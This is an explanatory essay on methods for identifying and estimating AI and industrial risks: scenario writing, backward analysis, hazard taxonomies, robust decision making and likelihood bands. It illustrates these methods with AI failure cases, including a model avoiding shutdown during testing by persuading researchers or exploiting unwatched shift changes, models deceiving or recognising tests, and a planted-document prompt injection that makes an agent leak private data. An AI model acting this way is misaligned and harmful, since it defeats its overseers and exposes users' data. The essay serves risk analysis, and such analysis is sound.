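Companies that develop advanced AI now have a formal reason to write such scenarios. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary but offers companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, a company that signs the safety chapter must identify the systemic risks of its model, develop scenarios for each one, then model and estimate the risk. The order is similar to that of dark speculation, but the code does not require separate groups to write the scenarios and estimate the risks.

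The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) calls only for scenarios that are appropriate in number and level of detail, and sets no minimum for either. According to its opening recitals, appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. This standard helps less with scenarios than with computer security, for example, because there is no agreed state of the art for how many scenarios a company should describe.

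This flexibility avoids a fixed quota, which would encourage companies to write ten versions of the same story, and a fixed level of detail, which would suit some risks better than others. But it also lets a company write one long account of a single stolen model, or twenty one-sentence accounts, and call either set appropriate. The regulator could ask for enough detail to estimate the damage, which only 12 of the 40 loss-of-control scenarios in the review by Stix and colleagues had. It could also ask for the list of combinations the company chose from, so that outsiders can see which ones it left out.

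## Searching for hazards when the system or its use is not settled

Detailed risk analysis is difficult when nobody has settled how people will use a system. A company could write twenty detailed scenarios for its AI model and learn a month later that customers have connected the model to their payroll software, which none of the scenarios covers. Developers who revise a product every week have the same difficulty, as does a town protecting its water supply from a saboteur.

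Analysts could add scenarios to cover payroll, but not to cover whatever customers connect next. They can instead base the analysis on something that changes more slowly than the system, such as the losses people want to avoid, the system's general properties, or a plan that somebody has to approve now. They can also date their conclusion and state what would make it invalid.

### Working back from a loss

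As in STPA, an analyst can start from the losses, which people can name without a design. For the town's water store, one loss is that residents drink contaminated water. An analyst who can't list every way into the store can still work back from that loss to what it requires. A contaminant has to get into the water, flow through the pipe to the houses, and arrive before anyone shuts off the supply. These conditions are the same for a roof tank, a reservoir or a design nobody has proposed yet.

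Working back also shows which safeguards help against an attacker who is free to choose. Suppose, with invented figures, that a saboteur would succeed with probability 0.1 through the hatch, 0.1 through the air vent and 0.5 through the inlet. A saboteur who picked at random would succeed with probability

(0.1 + 0.1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.23

but one who has looked at the site will use the inlet and succeed half the time. A better lock on the hatch makes no difference to that saboteur. A monitor on the outlet pipe that detects contamination and shuts off the supply in 80% of cases reduces the figure to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. It also works against an entrance that the analyst never listed. If that entrance has no protection at all, the monitor cuts the chance of success from 1 to 0.2.

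The saboteur may respond by choosing a poison that the monitor can't detect, and then the 80% no longer applies. The town still benefits, because it can study poisons at one pipe instead of guarding every possible way in.

In 2023, Koessler and Schuett recommended that AI companies use the fishbone method, a way of reasoning backward from an unwanted event to its causes. A team writes the event at the head of a fish-shaped diagram, draws categories of cause as the bones, and keeps asking how each cause might come about until the answers stop being useful. In Koessler and Schuett's aviation example, the event is a failed tyre. Under the category of equipment, the team might find mismatched tyres, which might in turn result from replacing an old tyre with a newer version.

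For AI, they suggest studying how a model could avoid being shut down during a test. The categories might be the model's dangerous abilities, the researchers and the test procedure. Analysts could then ask whether the model could persuade a researcher to leave it running, or whether there is a moment, such as a change of shift, when nobody is watching. The question about shifts applies to any model the company tests, including those it has not built yet.

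Koessler and Schuett warn that the diagram follows straight chains of causes, so it misses feedback loops such as competition between companies. If the team leaves out a category, it also misses every cause in it. The search also soon reaches questions about the particular system. For example, an analyst can't work out from the loss whether a model is persuasive enough to persuade a researcher.

### Starting from general properties

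Wisakanto and colleagues start with what an AI system can do, regardless of how its owners plan to use it. They accept that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm, so they sample the possibilities systematically. They also choose breadth over depth because they think "a mediocre answer to the right question" often matters more than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

Their taxonomy has four categories:

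| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Tasks the system can perform | Planning |
| Domain knowledge | Subjects it knows about | Weaknesses in computer security |
| Affordances | Inputs, settings and surroundings that let it act | Unrestricted internet access |
| Impact domains | Where the harm occurs | People's privacy, a power grid, an ecosystem |

Each category divides into groups, then into single properties, then into clusters of hazards and individual hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues aim for broad coverage at the upper levels but give only examples at the lower levels, so assessors have to extend them for their own system. For example, an assessor might take "phishing" from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques, and adapt it to messages that an AI system tailors to each victim. This hazard goes under knowledge of psychology.

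The assessor then examines the properties one at a time, using what Wisakanto and colleagues call bottleneck analysis. This means holding everything else fixed, raising one property to the highest level plausible for the system, and looking for the point at which a new kind of harm becomes possible. For example, a slight improvement in planning may only help a model write better timetables, but above some level of planning ability the model could also carry out a long deception.

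The assessor considers harm from a system succeeding at something nobody wants as well as harm from it failing at something people do want. Wisakanto and colleagues expect the larger harms to come from success, and ordinary tests are poor at finding these because they mostly measure errors. Success and failure can also occur together, as when a system plans well but overlooks side effects.

Properties can also be dangerous together when none is dangerous alone. A system with strong reasoning, knowledge of computer security and privileged access to a network could plan an attack that it could not plan if it lacked any one of them. A list of 20 properties contains 190 pairs but 1,140 groups of three, so assessors go through the pairs and look for larger combinations among threats that people already know or have imagined.

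This approach handles the payroll problem better than a list of uses does, because nobody has to predict that the system will be used for payroll. The connection to payroll software is a new affordance, so the assessor can revisit every hazard that involves acting on other software. However, someone has to tell the assessor about the connection.

### From a document to a privacy breach

A property becomes a risk only if a chain of events connects it to a harm. Wisakanto and colleagues trace these chains forwards from properties and backwards from harms. One of their examples is an AI agent that searches a store of documents before it answers a question.

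| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Property of the system | The agent takes outside documents into its store |
| Hazard near the property | An attacker submits a document containing hidden instructions |
| Intermediate step | The agent processes the document and keeps it |
| Way the risk spreads | An ordinary question later brings up the document, and the agent follows the instructions |
| Hazard near the harm | The agent forwards sensitive data to an outsider |
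| Harm | A breach of people's privacy |

The person who asks the ordinary question has done nothing wrong, and the attack may have happened months earlier. Testing only whether the agent refuses harmful requests would miss the attack, because nobody makes a harmful request.

Working backwards from the breach leads to different findings. For the data to get out this way, the agent must be able to read it, be able to send it outside, and treat text from a stranger as an instruction. Such text can come from emails, web pages and calendar invitations as well as documents, and an assessor who started from the document store might not think of these other sources. But someone who worked back only from a privacy breach would not notice that a planted document could also make the agent tell a nurse the wrong dose.

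The backward search also suggests having a person approve every message that leaves the company. The attacker's choice between a document and an email would then matter much less. The approval works like the monitor on the town's outlet pipe and has a similar weakness, since a hurried employee may approve a message that looks routine.

After tracing a chain, the assessor puts its severity and likelihood into broad bands and records the reasons. Wisakanto and colleagues let the categories overlap so that assessors miss less, whereas Kaplan and Garrick require that the scenarios in their list not overlap. The planted document, for example, could appear under both data management and computer security, so an assessor has to remove such duplicates before adding up the risks.

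There is little practical experience to judge the framework by. When Wisakanto and colleagues described it in 2025, their tool was an early version of a spreadsheet that users had only begun to test. The document example shows that the steps can produce a specific, believable hazard, but a security specialist might have found the same hazard without a taxonomy.

### Testing a plan in 25 futures

Planners sometimes don't need to know which future will arrive, because they only have to choose a plan that copes with most of them. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, an American research institute, developed this idea in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Their approach became known as robust decision making. Its basic steps are:

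1. Choose a plan, a measure of failure and a range for each uncertain input.
2. Calculate how the plan performs under many combinations of inputs.
3. Find the combinations in which it fails and describe what they have in common.
4. Revise the plan to deal with those failures, then test it again.

For example, a company might have AI agents that write code and staff who read every change before it goes live. Its 20 reviewers each have six hours a day for reading, or 7,200 minutes in total. Nobody knows how many changes the agents will produce next year or how long each will take to check. Five values for each of these two inputs give 25 possible futures. The table shows the minutes of review needed per day in each future, and the plan fails wherever that number exceeds 7,200.

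| Changes per day | 5 minutes each | 10 minutes each | 15 minutes each | 20 minutes each | 25 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| 400 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 (fails) | 10,000 (fails) |
| 600 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 9,000 (fails) | 12,000 (fails) | 15,000 (fails) |
| 800 | 4,000 | 8,000 (fails) | 12,000 (fails) | 16,000 (fails) | 20,000 (fails) |
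| 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 (fails) | 15,000 (fails) | 20,000 (fails) | 25,000 (fails) |

The plan fails in 13 of the 25 futures, but the chance of failure is not necessarily 52%, because nobody has shown that the futures are equally likely. Adding a row for 100 changes a day would lower the share of failures without making the company any safer.

The description of the failures is more useful than their number. They occur when

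changes per day × minutes per change > 7,200

so if a change takes 15 minutes to check, the reviewers fall behind above 480 changes a day. The company can count its changes and act before it gets there. In this example anyone can see the rule from the table. In a real study, a computer may run thousands of futures with many inputs, and analysts use statistical software to find a simple description of the failures.

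Next, the company revises the plan so that people read only changes to sensitive code, which we assume are half of all changes. The limit on the product of the two inputs rises to 14,400, and the plan fails in six futures instead of 13.

The managers need only a rough idea of the odds to decide whether the revision is worthwhile. If it costs $1 million a year and being overwhelmed would cost $5 million, the revision pays for itself when the chance that it will prevent this is above 20%. A manager who puts that chance at 30% and another who puts it at 70% can both support the change. They would have to settle their disagreement only if one of them thought the chance was below 20%.

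### Scenario planning for AI strategy

The company could fill in its table because it had a formula for the workload, but nobody has one for how a treaty would affect the chance of an AI catastrophe. Katzke's 2024 proposal for Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group, relies on judgement instead. Planners choose a few important uncertainties, combine them into scenarios and consider how well a strategy would work in each.

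Katzke recommends this partly because forecasts about AI had done poorly. In one survey, AI experts disagreed widely and gave different answers when a question's wording changed. In a tournament on existential risks, skilled forecasters and subject experts argued for months without agreeing on the danger from AI.

A small example makes nine scenarios by combining three timelines for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe. The timelines are about five years, about 20 years, and a "business as usual" case. People can reason through a grid of two uncertainties like this one, but Katzke puts the usual limit at four to six.

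Larger problems force planners to take shortcuts. Hua and Belfield, who studied whether European competition law would still work as AI developed, faced 486 combinations of uncertainties, so they mostly examined the uncertainties one at a time. Katzke objects that this hides the effects of combinations, and the code review example shows how serious that can be. The plan works at every volume in the table if each change takes five minutes to read, and at every reading time if there are 200 changes a day. Someone who started from the easiest future and varied one input at a time would therefore find no failures, although the plan fails in 13 of the combinations.

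The uncertainties that Kilian and colleagues considered could combine in 15,116,544 ways. They asked experts about each uncertainty and used a computer to reduce the answers to four typical scenarios. This makes the problem manageable, but Katzke points out that the four scenarios are only as accurate as the experts' predictions. The method is meant to reduce the need for forecasts, but planners still rely on them when choosing what to examine.

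Forecasts are still useful in Katzke's approach. If a strategy works in some scenarios and fails in others, planners know what to ask forecasters. Robust decision making leads to a similar question but can make it more precise, as with the limit of 7,200 minutes. Without a believable formula, that precision would be false, so a small set of scenarios is the more honest choice.

The planners also have to define success. Katzke wants strategies that keep reducing the danger, because a small constant risk accumulates. A 1% chance of catastrophe each year becomes a chance of about 63% over a century, so a strategy that looks good in every annual review could still fail over the long run.

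### What the lists leave out

Somebody has to write the lists of losses, properties and uncertain inputs, so the most important item may be missing. The table of 25 futures has this problem. In it, the revised plan succeeds if reviewers finish their reading, even if there is a harmful change in the half of the code that nobody reads. Adding more values for the two inputs would not reveal this, because the missing item is a third input.

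Touzet and colleagues give reasons to expect such gaps in any set of scenarios for general-purpose AI. Developers have no complete description of how a model works inside, and they cannot reliably predict from its behaviour in the laboratory how it will behave elsewhere. Touzet and colleagues also surveyed public examples in December 2025 and found that most covered a single area, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and often only part of the path from hazard to harm.

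The objection applies less to a list of losses than to a list of causes, because a list of losses is usually much shorter and people without technical knowledge can check it. The monitor on the outlet pipe protects against contamination through unlisted entrances, but only if "residents drink contaminated water" is on the list of losses.

Analysts can also estimate how much they have missed by comparing separate searches. Say one team finds 20 hazards, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15 hazards, or two thirds. If it found the same share of all hazards, the total is

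20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The two teams have found 25 hazards between them, so about five are missing. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches.

The estimate is likely to be too low. Some hazards are obvious to everyone, so the two lists overlap more than lists from independent searches would. Teams that use the same taxonomy may also miss the same hazards, so it is better for the second team to start elsewhere, for example from losses if the first started from properties. The calculation leaves out any hazard that neither team could have imagined. For such hazards, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend repeating the assessment and leaving a generous margin in the estimated risk.

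### Risk claims with a date

Knowing when to repeat an assessment requires a way to tell when the old one is no longer valid. The tank's overflow probability of 0.00118 could have come with a note: "Correct on 1 March. Void if anyone adds an inlet, if a year passes without a sensor test, or if the operator moves further from the tap." A builder who read the note before connecting the rainwater pipe would have known that the figure needed to be reassessed.

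Koessler and Schuett did something similar for their choice of methods. They began with more than 100 techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and recommended or encouraged ten. They left out techniques for making routine human work reliable because, in 2023, they saw no routine task at an AI company that could lead to catastrophe if done badly. They added that companies should reconsider this choice if employees began to oversee a dangerous AI system. Staff who review the code of powerful AI agents may now have such a task, so the 2023 selection is not reliable as current advice.

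AI companies have begun to put dates on their claims about risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models that Anthropic had deployed as of summer 2025, and found a very low but not negligible risk that they would take harmful actions of their own that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. According to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic also applied the conclusion to future models "within a specified scope of applicability". With such a scope, a claim can still apply after its date, until a new model falls outside the limits.

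Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models as of 15 July 2026. It puts the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, at "low". Anthropic divides the argument into separate claims, and an analyst could turn each one into a condition for reopening the assessment:

| Anthropic's claim | A reason to reopen it |
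|---|---|
| The models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities | A new test reveals an ability that earlier tests missed |
| Known misalignment is unlikely to do much harm | The company gives a model with a known fault access to more sensitive systems |
| Safeguards would probably limit several kinds of harm | An incident gets past the monitoring |
| The analysis of possible threats is sufficient | Harm occurs by a route that the report does not consider |

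Anthropic also lists limitations, including that a model's relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Either would make it hard to notice in time that a condition had been met.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess in October was that the risk had been low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They judged the Risk Report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

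How long the conclusion holds depends on why they agreed. If strong safeguards had kept the risk low, the same safeguards might also have worked for a more capable model. But the conclusion depends on what the models cannot do, so it gives no assurance about the next model, even if the company changes nothing else. Anthropic released Opus 5 after the July date, so readers of the October review already had reason to ask whether the conclusion held for a newer model.

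The review is also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues call it "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the conclusions did not change. Anthropic and the reviewers reached the same rating from the same evidence, for partly different reasons, so their agreement supports the rating less strongly than agreement between two separate investigations would.

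A dated risk assessment can still be wrong on the date it is made. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic lowered an earlier assessment of its protection against known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its filters. The company had not noticed the gap, and no new model had made the earlier assessment outdated, so a rule that required a new analysis only for each new model would not have helped.

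Touzet and colleagues want companies to update their risk models with results from evaluations, incidents and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. This is better than waiting for the next scheduled report, but it depends on tests that can still detect a change. The same blog post reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether AI can automate research had saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further progress. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

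## Estimating likelihood when the scenario is only partly specified

Anthropic and METR both rated the catastrophic risk from the July models as low. Assessors who agree on a word like "low" can still disagree about the risk. In ASSURANCE, a European exercise, seven expert teams analysed the same ammonia store, but different teams meant different things by "likely event" (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002, *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*).

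A numerical probability is harder to misread than a verbal one, but people still need to know what it measures. Rolling a die many times shows how likely a six is, but the next ten years will happen only once, so "a 5% chance of catastrophe" in that period expresses the estimator's judgement about the evidence. If the scenario leaves out details, the number also depends on how the estimator filled them in.

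Lauridsen and colleagues describe three kinds of uncertainty in a risk estimate, and the estimate for the water tank had all three. Parameter uncertainty concerns the inputs, such as whether the valve sticks once in 100 fillings or once in 50. Modelling uncertainty concerns how the inputs combine. With the same parts, connecting the sensor to the valve as well as the alarm made an overflow almost eighteen times as likely. Completeness uncertainty concerns what the analyst left out, such as the rainwater pipe. The organisers of ASSURANCE could quantify only parameter uncertainty.

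### A range for one pathway

Suppose the town builds a store with a computer-controlled pump, and a councillor asks how likely an attacker is to cut off the water next year. The analyst starts with one pathway, in which someone uses an AI model to break into the pump's controls. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest dividing such a pathway into whether the ability exists, whether someone misuses it if it does, and whether harm follows if they do. The analyst can't give exact probabilities and writes down ranges instead:

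| Step | Lowest | Highest | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| An available AI model can plan a working attack | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Someone tries it on the town, if a model can plan it | 0.05 | 0.4 | 8 |
| The water stops, if someone tries | 0.2 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| All three | 0.001 | 0.18 | 180 |

The last row comes from multiplying the three lowest values and then the three highest. An analyst who wanted a single figure might multiply the midpoints:

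0.3 × 0.225 × 0.55 = 0.037

A councillor who saw only "3.7%" would not know that the same judgements allow a figure 37 times lower or almost five times higher. The 3.7% is the average if every value in each range is equally likely and errors in the three estimates are unrelated, but the analyst stated neither assumption.

The wide range can still settle some decisions. If the town would install a hand-operated backup pump for any risk above 0.0005, it should install one. If it would do so only for a risk above 0.25, this pathway doesn't justify the cost. For a threshold of 0.01, the range doesn't settle the decision, and the analyst should start with the second step, which contributes most to the spread. Narrowing the estimate for that step to between 0.1 and 0.2 would narrow the result to between 0.002 and 0.09.

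The probabilities can be multiplied because each one after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying estimates made separately would give the wrong answer if the steps depend on each other. For example, if two safeguards each fail 10% of the time but always fail together, the chance that both fail is 10%, not the 1% that multiplying would give. Touzet and colleagues found that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook such dependencies.

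If the analyst's ranges are right, the total risk the councillor asked about is at least 0.001, because every attack along this pathway cuts off the water. But 0.18 is a maximum only for this pathway. An attacker could also bribe the caretaker. If the chance of losing the water that way is between 0.01 and 0.1, the total for the two pathways is at least 0.01 and could be as high as 0.28. A third pathway that nobody has listed could raise the total further, and the calculation sets no limit on the increase.

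### The same inputs in a different structure

The way an analyst arranges the steps can affect the estimate more than the probabilities assigned to them. If a catastrophe happens only when six things all go wrong, each with an independent 50% chance, its probability is 1/64, or about 1.6%. If people avoid the catastrophe only when six things all go right, with the same chances, the probability of catastrophe is 63/64, or about 98.4%.

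In 2021, Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps that would all have to go badly. Nate Soares objected in 2022 that catastrophe could be the default outcome, prevented only if several things go well.

A 2023 forum essay tested a smaller change to Carlsmith's model, which was to add timing. Without timing, the model can't represent someone solving the alignment problem (how to make AI reliably do what people intend) before a catastrophe would have happened. The essay used dates from a survey of people interested in AI risk and simulated thousands of times whether a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, a solution to alignment or an unrelated disaster would come first. The probabilities of Carlsmith's steps stayed the same, but the estimated risk fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%.

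Comparing only the average dates of a catastrophe and its solution can overstate the risk. Suppose the catastrophe would come in 2050 or 2060 and the solution in 2055 or 2065, with all four combinations equally likely. Going by the average dates, 2055 and 2060, the solution comes too late. But it comes in time if it arrives in 2055 and the catastrophe would come in 2060. That happens a quarter of the time, so a 10% risk falls to 7.5%. In the survey, the median date for a catastrophe was also slightly earlier than the median date for a solution, but about a fifth of the responses put the solution first.

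The 6.7% figure deserves little weight. A professional modeller with no expertise in AI risk wrote the essay, and later found some of the survey questions ambiguous. Part of the reduction came from other disasters happening first, which is not reassuring. A change of a third is also small compared with the 180-fold range for the water attack. The essay better supports its more general complaint that people who estimate AI risk argue about the probabilities and seldom examine the structure.

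### Bands and written assumptions

Wisakanto and colleagues define nine bands of likelihood. The top band, LL-8, runs from 1 in 10 up to certainty. LL-7 runs from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and each lower band is ten times less likely than the one above it, down to LL-1, which starts at 1 in 100 million. LL-0 is for practically impossible events, those less likely than 1 in a trillion. The published table has no band for likelihoods between 1 in a trillion and 1 in 100 million.

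The water attack's estimated likelihood, 0.001 to 0.18, spans three bands, from LL-6 to LL-8. Under the framework, assessors should record the highest estimate they consider reasonable, so as not to understate the risk. If they thought the top of the range reasonable, they would enter LL-8.

A second scale measures severity, and a table turns the two ratings into a risk level from 0 to 9. If losing the water would cause $200 million in damage, rated "tragic", the risk level is 4 for LL-6 and 5 for both LL-7 and LL-8. A 180-fold disagreement about likelihood therefore changes the risk level by one point. This saves assessors from arguing over differences they can't resolve, but a safeguard that cut the likelihood from 18% to 2% would also leave the risk level unchanged.

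Assessors also have to write down what lies behind each rating. For every pathway, the record includes:

- the steps, and the period the estimate covers;
- the main assumptions and the reasons for them;
- how good and how relevant the evidence is;
- possible biases, and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong.

It is easy to forget that the likelihood level depends on the period covered. A steady 5% risk per year belongs in LL-7, but over five years it comes to about 23%, which belongs in LL-8.

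The record matters most when the evidence fits a step imperfectly. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of testers who get past a model's safety filter in 30% of attempts. An assessor can't just enter 0.3 for the step in which a criminal gets past the filter, because the criminal may have more time or less skill than the testers. The assessor records the 30% as partial evidence and explains any adjustment. If several assessors disagree widely, they compare their reasons before revising their estimates, but they don't have to reach full agreement.

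The framework's table gives everyday examples to help people picture small probabilities, but some are in the wrong band and could mislead users. It lists rolling a double six three times in a row under LL-6, although the chance is 1 in 46,656, which belongs in LL-4. Since the scale's designers misplaced a dice roll by two bands, assessors will probably make larger errors when estimating the likelihood of a cyberattack.

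The other problem is that the summary shows the highest risk level among the scenarios and does not add them up. Ten independent scenarios with a 5% chance each all belong in LL-7, but the chance that at least one happens is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

which belongs in LL-8. The summary therefore shows the worst single pathway, even though the assessors chose cautious estimates throughout.

### Separating chance from ignorance

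A range doesn't show how much of the uncertainty comes from chance and how much from ignorance. The CSET report *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) argues that ignorance dominates in questions about AI catastrophe and that probability handles ignorance badly. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.

Lohn explains the problem with a die. You have seen three of its six faces: one has a star and two are blank. Three similar questions about the next roll have different answers:

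| Question | Reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How probable is a star? | One of the three faces you have seen has a star | 1/3 |
| How confident can you be of a star? | You know of one star among six faces | 1/6 |
| How plausible is a star? | Only two of the six faces are certainly blank | 4/6 |

The second answer is called Belief, and it measures the evidence for an outcome. The third is Plausibility, which is 1 minus the evidence against that outcome. The gap between them, 3/6, measures ignorance. Once you have seen every face, the gap is zero and all three answers are the same.

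The true chance of a star is between 1/6 and 4/6, depending on the hidden faces, so Belief and Plausibility act here as lower and upper limits. The answer of 1/3 requires the extra assumption that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones. Lohn warns that the two measures don't always work as limits on a probability, especially after an analyst has combined judgments from experts who contradict each other.

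For an AI catastrophe, an expert would divide a total of 1 among certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). For the die, these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The probability leaves out the ignorance:

p = C / (C + N)

Lohn uses this to reinterpret a study in which a sceptical group put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.001 and a concerned group put it at 0.25. The groups could in theory agree completely about the evidence for extinction:

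| Group | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.25 |

In this case, they would disagree only about how strong the evidence against extinction is. Nobody asked the groups for these figures, and their stated reasons suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for extinction. But the example shows that a probability can rest on very little evidence. If the concerned group reduced its certainty that extinction won't happen from 0.0015 to 0.0005, its probability of extinction would double to 0.5.

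The same ambiguity affects any attempt to combine experts. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another, working independently, is 20% certain. If the remaining 85% and 80% are ignorance, neither expert has any evidence against a catastrophe. The combined Belief is

1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32

and the Plausibility is 1. If the 85% and 80% mean certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the combined Belief falls to 0.03 or 0.042, depending on the rule for handling the conflict. An analyst who heard only "15%" and "20%" could thus reach answers that differ tenfold. Experts who have read the same articles are not independent, and combining them calls for yet another rule, which works more like an average.

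Lohn accepts that having several rules that give different and sometimes paradoxical results is a serious shortcoming. Experts may also be worse at estimating Belief than probability because they have had less practice. Lohn proposes that policymakers keep asking for the probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against it.

Those questions would help with the water attack by showing whether the analyst's 0.05 for the second step comes from police records or from a lack of information. They would not reveal a missing pathway. We can count the die's hidden faces because we know it has six in total, but an analyst who has found three ways to cut off a town's water doesn't know how many others there are.

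### Cyberattacks and loss of control

Some AI risks are more concrete than others. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has built quantitative models of criminals using AI for cyberattacks. In the method Carlucci and colleagues describe, analysts take the steps of an attack from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, assign each step a probability and combine the probabilities.

The catalogue reduces uncertainty about the structure. Two teams that start from it will probably agree that the attacker needs some way into the network but disagree about how often a deceptive email works. Records of past attacks are less reliable for estimating the inputs. Experts who reviewed Wisakanto and colleagues' framework warned that threat models built on familiar weaknesses may miss changes in what attackers can do. If AI lets an unskilled criminal do what once took a skilled team, the past success rate may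 still apply to each attempt, but an estimate of the number of attempts based on past records will be wrong.

Carlucci and colleagues rejected this method for loss of control, which has no agreed steps, no catastrophic precedent and no mature tests of how models tend to behave. Without agreed steps, each analyst would structure the scenario differently.

An estimate is possible even without a catastrophic case. The rule for unlisted overflows, 1/(n + 2), gives a 20% chance of a catastrophe in the year after three quiet ones. But as with a tank that has hardly been used, this figure comes almost entirely from the starting assumption, so it is barely an estimate of AI risk.

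Better tests would help with only some of the steps. Lohn cites a result suggesting that models keep up a deception 85% of the time, but experts still don't know when a model would begin to deceive or how society would respond. In the water attack, if the analyst learned that the third step had a probability of exactly 0.85, the overall estimate would still range from 0.004 to 0.17, a factor of 40.

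Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, take a more favourable view of numbers. They want analysts to write scenarios with quantification in mind and to base the calculation on the causal links in the scenario. They complain that developers mostly measure what a model can do because that is what they have tests for. A score on a hacking test is an input to a risk estimate, but analysts can't tell from it who would use the model, against whom, or how much damage would follow.

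The disagreement is narrower than it seems. Carlucci and colleagues object to estimating loss of control from public information, but not to quantifying AI risk in general, and one of the four also works at SaferAI. Touzet and colleagues accept that precise figures aren't always feasible and allow categories or rating scales instead. The UK's National Risk Register, for example, places dangers as different as pandemics and cyberattacks on a grid of likelihood and impact.

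There is still disagreement about whether analysts should design scenarios so that they can be quantified. A team that needed a chain of steps with a probability for each might leave out gradual loss of control, such as the drift that the FRAM analysis described, in which no single step fails. Or it might force the drift into a chain that misses the danger. Designing scenarios to be quantified therefore suits cyberattacks, which already come in steps, better than slow changes in an organisation.

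### Seven teams and one ammonia store

Estimates for an AI catastrophe have no track record, but the ASSURANCE exercise, which ran from 1998 to 2001, shows how well experts agree about a system that exists. Teams of experts assessed a plant that stored up to 15,000 tonnes of refrigerated ammonia in one tank and smaller amounts in ten pressurised tanks, and received deliveries by ship, truck and pipeline. According to Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000), in *ASSURANCE*, the teams read the plant's documents, visited for two days and then sent in questions. They adopted common assumptions where questions remained.

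All seven teams assessed an agreed set of accidents, and six estimated frequencies. For a truck's loading arm breaking or coming loose, one team's estimate was equivalent to once in 270 years and another's to once in almost seven million years. The estimates would range from LL-2 to LL-6 in the bands used by Wisakanto and colleagues.

The organisers found that some of the causes were simple misunderstandings. For example, when the teams estimated how often a certain pipe would break, they had assumed lengths from 10 to 900 metres. The organisers then specified the pipe lengths, hours of use and number of deliveries, and the teams recalculated.

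| Accident | Highest ÷ lowest estimate at first | After fixing these facts |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| Ship's loading arm breaks or comes loose | 1,400 | 615 |
| Truck's loading arm breaks or comes loose | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

Agreeing on the facts almost removed the disagreement about the pipe. Lauridsen and colleagues write that the spread generally fell to a factor of between 10 and 100, except for the truck's loading arm. But their figures show that the ship's loading arm also remained well outside that range, and that the disagreement about the truck's tank grew.

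The outlying estimate for the truck's loading arm came from a team that considered four causes: a mechanical break, the truck moving by accident, a defective joint and a badly connected joint. The team found general failure data only for the first and had to guess the others, and those guesses made up most of its estimate. Excluding this team would narrow the spread, leaving the highest estimate 40 times the lowest, but the team may have been right to include a driver who pulls away with the hose attached. Leaving out a cause because nobody has data on it makes estimates agree more closely without making them more accurate.

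The teams also interpreted vague terms differently. Some took a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that all the ammonia escaped at once. Others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one assumed that 40% of the roof would break. For one set of weather conditions, their estimates of how far a deadly concentration would spread ranged from 250 metres to almost five kilometres. Lauridsen and colleagues rated the definition of the scenario as the most important source of uncertainty, ahead of the failure data and the computer models.

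They also mention an earlier exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which each team's own error range was much narrower than the differences between teams. The same problem could affect the range for the water attack, because only one analyst wrote it and a second might produce a range that doesn't overlap with it.

ASSURANCE may exaggerate the problem in one respect, because an ordinary risk analysis more closely involves the plant's staff, who would know how long the pipe is. But Markert and colleagues report that an exercise with 11 teams around 1990 also found very large differences, and its organisers could not trace the causes in enough detail. The six ASSURANCE teams that estimated frequencies largely agreed on which accidents were most and least likely, so their rankings were more reliable than their frequency estimates.

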